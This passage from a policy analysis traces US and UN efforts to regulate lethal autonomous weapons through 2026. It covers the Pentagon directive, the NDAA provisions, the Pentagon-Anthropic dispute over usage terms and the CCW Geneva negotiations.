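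The revision also created an Autonomous Weapon System Working Group to advise the senior officials. Its members represent the three under secretaries, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the general counsel, the chief digital and AI officer, and the director of operational test and evaluation, whose office tests weapons under realistic conditions. This partly addresses Payne's concern about legal review, because it puts lawyers in the same group as people who understand the software and the tests. But the group only works on weapons that reach the senior level, so it doesn't provide a simulator to service lawyers who review other weapons. The Pentagon could also abolish the group with another revision.

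After that revision, Congress passed its first provisions on the subject in three successive National Defense Authorization Acts (NDAAs), the yearly laws that set defense policy. Section 251 of the act for fiscal year 2024 requires the secretary of defense to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, describing the change and the reasons for it. Section 1066 of the 2025 act requires an annual report, through December 31, 2029, on the approval and deployment of LAWS by the United States. Section 1061 of the 2026 act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver under the directive.

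All three are weaker forms of the reporting option Payne proposed. He had in mind reports at intermediate stages, when a committee that disliked a weapon could still cut its funding before the military had it. Section 1066 comes closest, but it covers weapons that the Pentagon has approved or deployed and calls for a report only once a year, so the committees may hear of a weapon after troops have it. Section 251 also relates to the regulation option, but it lets Congress only follow changes to the rules, not set them. Section 1061 is narrow and probably the most useful of the three, because a waiver lets a weapon skip the senior review it would otherwise need, and officials would be most tempted to grant one for an urgent wartime request.

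The long-standing problem of defining LAWS could leave a gap in the Pentagon's annual report to Congress under Section 1066. If the Pentagon uses the directive's classes, a drone such as Anduril's Altius would not count as a LAWS so long as an operator approves each attack, even though a change of orders could make it autonomous. The report would then leave out weapons that could operate autonomously but that the Pentagon does not treat as autonomous.

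### The dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the best-known limit on American autonomous weapons was a company's terms of use, a limit Payne had not listed. Sayler described the dispute over those terms in *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a short Congressional Research Service paper dated March 13 and updated on April 21.

In July 2025, the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Its staff used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, for intelligence analysis and operational planning, among other things. They reportedly also used it in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic reportedly asked how the Pentagon was using the model, and officials took this as a sign the company might object to some missions and try to restrict them. They asked Anthropic and other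 AI companies to allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes".

Anthropic was willing to adapt its policy but refused two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but argued that today's most advanced AI systems are not reliable enough to power them. On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk to national security and barred defense contractors from working with it.

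The Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude, or any comparable model, inside an autonomous weapon, so the clause blocked no known program. It was arguably redundant as long as the directive stayed in force and nobody waived the review, because the senior reviewers should reject an unreliable weapon anyway. But a contract would bind the Pentagon even if the directive changed, which made it a stronger guarantee and also explains why officials disliked it. The clause's effect was limited because the Pentagon could buy from another company. OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology.

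Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts on March 9. A district court in California granted it a preliminary injunction on March 26, but the federal appeals court in Washington refused on April 8 to suspend the Pentagon's measures. The Congressional Research Service's April update describes the second ruling as undoing the first, but later events don't fit that description, because the two courts were considering parallel designations. The California judge, Rita Lin, ruled against the government again in August, finding that it had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic". That decision was still in effect in late September, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

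The appeals court ruled two to one for the Pentagon in its own case on September 25. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies the law at issue as a 2018 act on the security of federal purchasing. The majority held that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unsettled contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier that openly enforces limits on its product does not pose the kind of danger the statute covers. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

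Both sides were arguing about reliability but meant different things by it. Amodei feared that the model would make mistakes when used in a weapon, while the Pentagon feared that a restricted model would not carry out a commander's lawful orders. The courts ruled on the Pentagon's concern and on the government's motives, so they did not decide whether such a model is fit to select targets.

Sayler's paper lists three main options for Congress: write the directive's requirements into law, require more notification, or restrict funds for autonomous weapons or for some military uses of AI. Payne had listed all three ten years earlier. Another CRS report, released on July 31, considered the effects on the AI industry. According to MeriTalk's summary of it, Congress could investigate the Pentagon's power to designate companies, legislate on sensitive uses of AI, or wait for the courts.

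The July report also covers an attempt at export control. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals, even those inside the United States, from using its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer until the department lifted the order on June 30. Payne had imagined controls on dual-use technology as a way to slow the spread of weapons. Such a control on a general-purpose model with customers everywhere can also cut off users in the country that imposes it.

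### The 2027 defense bill and the next directive

Several senators proposed firmer rules during the dispute. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would bar the Pentagon from using AI to authorize a nuclear launch, carry out lethal drone strikes without explicit human authorization, or conduct mass surveillance. Senator Adam Schiff's Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act would require a designated human commander to keep final authority over any use of force by autonomous or semi-autonomous AI weapons. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act would restrict fully autonomous weapons and the use of AI for domestic surveillance and nuclear purposes.

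The effect of these bills would depend on how officials read them. Slotkin's bill would ban a Harpy-like drone that searches for radars by itself if "explicit human authorization" means approval of each target, but would allow it if a commander only has to authorize the launch. The phrase "final authority" in Schiff's bill has a similar weakness, because a commander's decision to send out a swarm arguably counts as exercising that authority.

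The proposal that got furthest was more moderate. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced a bill on June 8, and the Senate Armed Services Committee put most of it into its draft of the fiscal year 2027 NDAA, which it finished on June 10. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Republican majority accepted the text. The draft also includes large parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Kelly aimed to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026).

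This would be the regulation by statute that Payne described, writing the directive's review process and its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law so the Pentagon could no longer drop them without a vote in Congress. It would also make the standard more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and to intervene or end its attack, with a fail-safe that allows manual control. The weapon would have to record the data and logic by which it selected targets. The Pentagon would keep a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Nobody could use AI for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but the committee left out Gillibrand's ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons.

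Some of these duties conflict with a main reason for having LAWS, which is that they can keep fighting after losing contact with an operator. A timer set before launch might count as a way to end the attack, but not as supervision or manual control. Read strictly, the text would outlaw weapons that operate out of contact, yet the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. The sections, as the Arms Control Association summarizes them, do not specify which aim takes priority.

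The record-keeping rule could help prosecutors find out why a weapon struck civilians. It would be harder to apply to a drone that destroys itself on impact, unless the drone transmits its records first. A neural network's records can also show what it detected without making clear why the weapon struck. The committee assigned the work under the testing rule to the director of operational test and evaluation, but the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

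Congress had not settled the matter by autumn 2026. By mid-October, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, the full House had passed its version of the bill, but the Senate text they compared it with was still the committee's. A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging lawmakers to include such limits. No final text appears to have been public by early December 2026.

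Meanwhile, the Pentagon was preparing to use more of these weapons. The Senate committee's bill would also create a robot-warfare command under a four-star general (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30 without waiting for the bill. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for firming up the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

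The directive may also have changed. The White House memorandum that Tan discussed in Just Security on July 24 gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update it, so the deadline had passed by late October. No new version appears to have become public by early December. If the Pentagon has revised the directive, section 251 requires it to inform the defense committees within 30 days and explain its reasons.

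## The Geneva talks, from the 2016 report to November 2026

Congress can write rules only for the United States, but many of the campaigners Payne cites wanted an international treaty and hoped to get one through the CCW. The CCW's rules about weapons are mostly in its five protocols, each of which bans or restricts a particular kind, such as blinding lasers. Rules on LAWS could become a sixth protocol. The parties agreed in 2013 to examine LAWS, which led to the expert meetings of 2014 and 2015. Payne noted that the Senate would have to approve any new protocol, and that even a less formal agreement might need legislation to carry it out.

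The United States signed the CCW in April 1982 and ratified it in March 1995. Payne's CRS paper gives the correct year of ratification, but CRS's later paper on the Geneva talks wrongly says the United States became a party in 1982, before the treaty came into force in December 1983. The United States did not accept the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers until 2009, so it might also join a LAWS protocol long after other states had agreed on one.

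### Could a ban work?

The skeptics in Payne's report doubted that anyone could enforce a ban without an elaborate inspection system, which they did not expect states to accept. Blinding lasers and landmines are easier to police than LAWS. Burned retinas are evidence that someone used a blinding laser, and inspectors can watch a government blow up its mines. But a drone that chose its own target leaves the same wreckage as one that a pilot steered. Inspectors would probably need the weapon's software or records to tell which it was, and armies keep both secret.

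The objection that civilian companies would develop the technology anyway is a good argument against banning research but a weaker one against banning use. The knowledge used to make pesticides can also be used to make nerve gas, and states have banned the gas without closing pesticide plants. The comparison is imperfect because inspectors can visit a plant and track the chemicals it buys, whereas a supervised drone may need only a software update to become autonomous.

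Supporters expected a ban to slow development even in countries that refused to join, so they did not think it needed perfect enforcement. It could shrink the export market or make allies reluctant to fight alongside an army that uses the weapon. A ban would probably have the least effect on countries that fear for their survival. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all neighbors of Russia, announced that they would leave the landmine treaty. Governments willing to leave that treaty are unlikely to accept a ban on a new weapon they think they need.

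Russia has argued in Geneva that there is no proper legal precedent for banning an entire class of weapons in advance. The blinding-laser protocol comes close to being one, but it bans only lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, not other military lasers. It is therefore a better precedent for banning some LAWS, such as those that target people, than for banning them all.

### Principles and a declaration

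Eight months after Payne's report, the parties decided to replace the informal meetings with a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). The group began work in 2017 and decides by consensus, so any government can block wording it opposes.

In August 2019, CRS published a separate two-page paper on the talks, *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2019; IF11294). Zelin Liu and Michael Moodie, who wrote the first version, found that six years of debate had produced no specific policy recommendations. Governments agreed that the law of armed conflict applied to LAWS and that humans must keep appropriate levels of judgment over them, but did not agree on what either point required. A government that accepted both points could therefore either build LAWS or conclude that the law already forbade them.

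Later that year the parties endorsed 11 guiding principles, including that the law of armed conflict applies to LAWS, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use force, and that states must consider the risk of terrorists acquiring the weapons. CRS dated the principles to 2018 in its 2021 versions and to 2019 in its 2025 version. Both dates have some basis, since the GGE drew up ten principles in 2018 and the parties endorsed the list of 11 in November 2019.

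Several governments preferred a nonbinding text to a ban. France and Germany suggested a political declaration, and the United States suggested a voluntary code of conduct, according to the December 2021 version of the Congressional Research Service report. In November 2023 the State Department issued its own declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, outside the CCW. It covers all military AI and states that its use must comply with applicable international law. About 60 states had endorsed it by November 2024, but Russia and China had not. Russia could not veto a declaration made outside the CCW, but the declaration does not restrain Russia or China, the two rivals that worry Congress most.

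### Who wants a ban?

The CRS paper has a table of the states for and against a "preemptive" ban. CRS uses that word because the Geneva talks exclude existing weapons. China has its own column in each of these four versions.

| Version | For a ban | Against | Changes since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRS, August 2019 | 26 | 12 | |
| CRS, April 2021 | 28 | 11 | Jordan and Namibia added to supporters; Belgium and Sweden dropped from opponents, New Zealand added |
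| CRS, December 2021 | 29 | 11 | New Zealand moved to supporters; India added to opponents |
| CRS, February 2025 | 29 | 11 | None |

The table makes support for new rules look smaller and more static than it was. By September 2026, 130 states had backed some kind of legally binding instrument, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, a monitoring group linked to the Stop Killer Robots campaign. Such an instrument could regulate LAWS without banning them all, so a state can be among the 130 but not among CRS's 29. Belgium, which CRS listed as opposing a ban in 2019, was one of seven countries that proposed treaty negotiations in 2026.

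Which countries support a ban also matters more than how many do. In 2019 Liu and Moodie named seven countries as the most capable of developing LAWS soon: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Israel and South Korea. None of the seven supported a full ban. American diplomats argued that LAWS could spare civilians and that existing law was sufficient. Russian diplomats also said the weapons could strike more accurately.

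China's position is harder to classify. In 2018 its delegation supported a ban on using LAWS but not on developing them. According to the 2025 version of the Congressional Research Service report, China later supported banning only "unacceptable" LAWS, meaning weapons that are lethal, autonomous, impossible to shut off, and able to kill indiscriminately and learn on their own.

Analysts cited by CRS say such weapons would already be illegal. The law of armed conflict forbids weapons that an army cannot direct at a military target. It also requires attackers to call off a strike if they learn that the target is civilian, which nobody could do with a weapon that cannot be stopped. China's proposed ban would cover only weapons that meet all five conditions, so a weapon with a working off switch would be "acceptable". China can therefore support a ban in public without giving up anything it could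 lawfully use. Some analysts cited in earlier versions of the CRS report called China's position "strategic ambiguity".

### Three attempts at a definition

Britain, like China, defined LAWS narrowly. As late as 2021, CRS reported that Britain reserved the term for systems capable of human-level cognition, which would have excluded every weapon then in use. The GGE moved away from that approach, and in November 2024 it provisionally defined a LAWS as a system that can "identify and/or select, and engage a target" without human intervention in those tasks. CRS calls this similar to the Pentagon's definition, since both depend on the operator's role rather than the machine's sophistication.

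But "and/or" makes the Geneva version broader. Payne's robot hunting one man is only semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's directive, but the 2024 wording would cover it because the robot still has to identify him by itself. Under the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a weapon must "identify, select, and engage" a target to count as a LAWS. This arguably excludes the robot again, although the text adds that a weapon can still count if a human set the target's parameters.

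The GGE reworked the definition at its final session, which ended on September 4, 2026. Hours before the group adopted its report, its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained the new wording, according to a machine transcript published by the United Nations. The definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended, so it would seem to cover a South Korean gun tower that can fire by itself, even while its orders require human consent. Payne had advised lawmakers to concentrate on conditions of use instead. A government can't escape a capability test by changing an order, but the test may also cover many weapons that armies never use autonomously.

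In den Bosch also explained the phrase "specific group of targets", which is much like the "specific target group" in the Pentagon's directive. It means a group, such as a particular formation, that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves identified. Weapons aimed at such a group appear to fall outside the definition, but it covers the Harpy because the drone picks its own target from a category, hostile radars. The explanation does not settle Tan's case of the tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive.

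In its March 2026 primer, the Congressional Research Service still told Congress that international forums used no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems. That statement now needs qualifying because of the new wording, although in den Bosch called it only a "working characterization".

### What the draft rules would change

The 2025 rolling text also contained draft rules that called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under these rules, states should limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. States should also prevent a weapon from significantly changing its mission without human intervention, including by learning during the mission. In Payne's terms, these limits would raise target specificity and lower execution flexibility.

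However, the text only recommends these limits. Its firmest prohibitions mostly cover what is already illegal, such as attacks on civilians and weapons that nobody can use lawfully, so they have much the same weakness as China's proposal. One recommendation would go further and restrict LAWS to "military objects", which, read literally, would rule out using them against soldiers.

The group adopted its final report by consensus, but governments did not agree on what they had accepted. Turkey said it was ready to join the consensus, but added that the text created no new legal standards, did not require constant human control and should not become a step toward a binding instrument. Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

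### The November 2026 conference

The GGE's mandate expired in 2026, so the CCW's 128 parties had to decide at their Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on November 16, what would follow it. Automated Decision Research had already counted 70 of them in favor of negotiating on the basis of the GGE's text. According to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 163 states also backed a resolution that autumn in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament. The figure was 156 a year earlier.

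Those votes show broad concern but overstate support for a treaty. General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, and the 2025 one only asked the CCW's parties to finish the GGE's text "with a view to future negotiation", as Stop Killer Robots (2025) reported. The conference itself offers a better measure. By its midpoint, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. That might have been enough in a vote, but under the consensus rule one objection could block the instrument.

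Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations before the meeting, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted them to begin by the end of the year. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes a report by the news site Swissinfo that the United States was among the countries that opposed a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

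Løvold (2026) gives the most detailed account of the last night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a newsletter from Lex International, which advocates a treaty. Supporters first gave up the word "protocol", which would have implied binding rules, and accepted an "instrument" with binding and nonbinding elements. At about two in the morning the draft read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3:30 the draft contained neither. The conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, confirmed that some countries had rejected "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

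The parties therefore have two years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but they have not decided what legal force it will have. Thöni said the work should establish which weapons the law of armed conflict forbids and which ones states can regulate. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". In a statement that Ziegler also reproduced, the Swiss foreign ministry called it a significant step forward.

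Earlier mandates give the Swiss view some support. In December 2021 the parties told the GGE to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in United Nations, 2025), and now they have asked for the instrument itself. But the veto that weakened the latest mandate will still apply in 2028, so a government that wants delay can take part for two years and then reject the result.

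Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty must pursue it elsewhere. Governments negotiated the landmine and cluster munitions treaties outside the CCW, where no single country could block them. A LAWS treaty made that way could be stricter and might come sooner, but the states most able to build the weapons would probably stay out.

A CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it, so the United States could let one be adopted and never join. American resistance to a binding text makes more sense if officials fear that a treaty would put pressure on countries outside it, as ban supporters hope. The choice between a protocol and a political declaration also affects Congress, because the Senate would have to approve a protocol before the United States could join, while the president could endorse a declaration without a vote, as happened in 2023.
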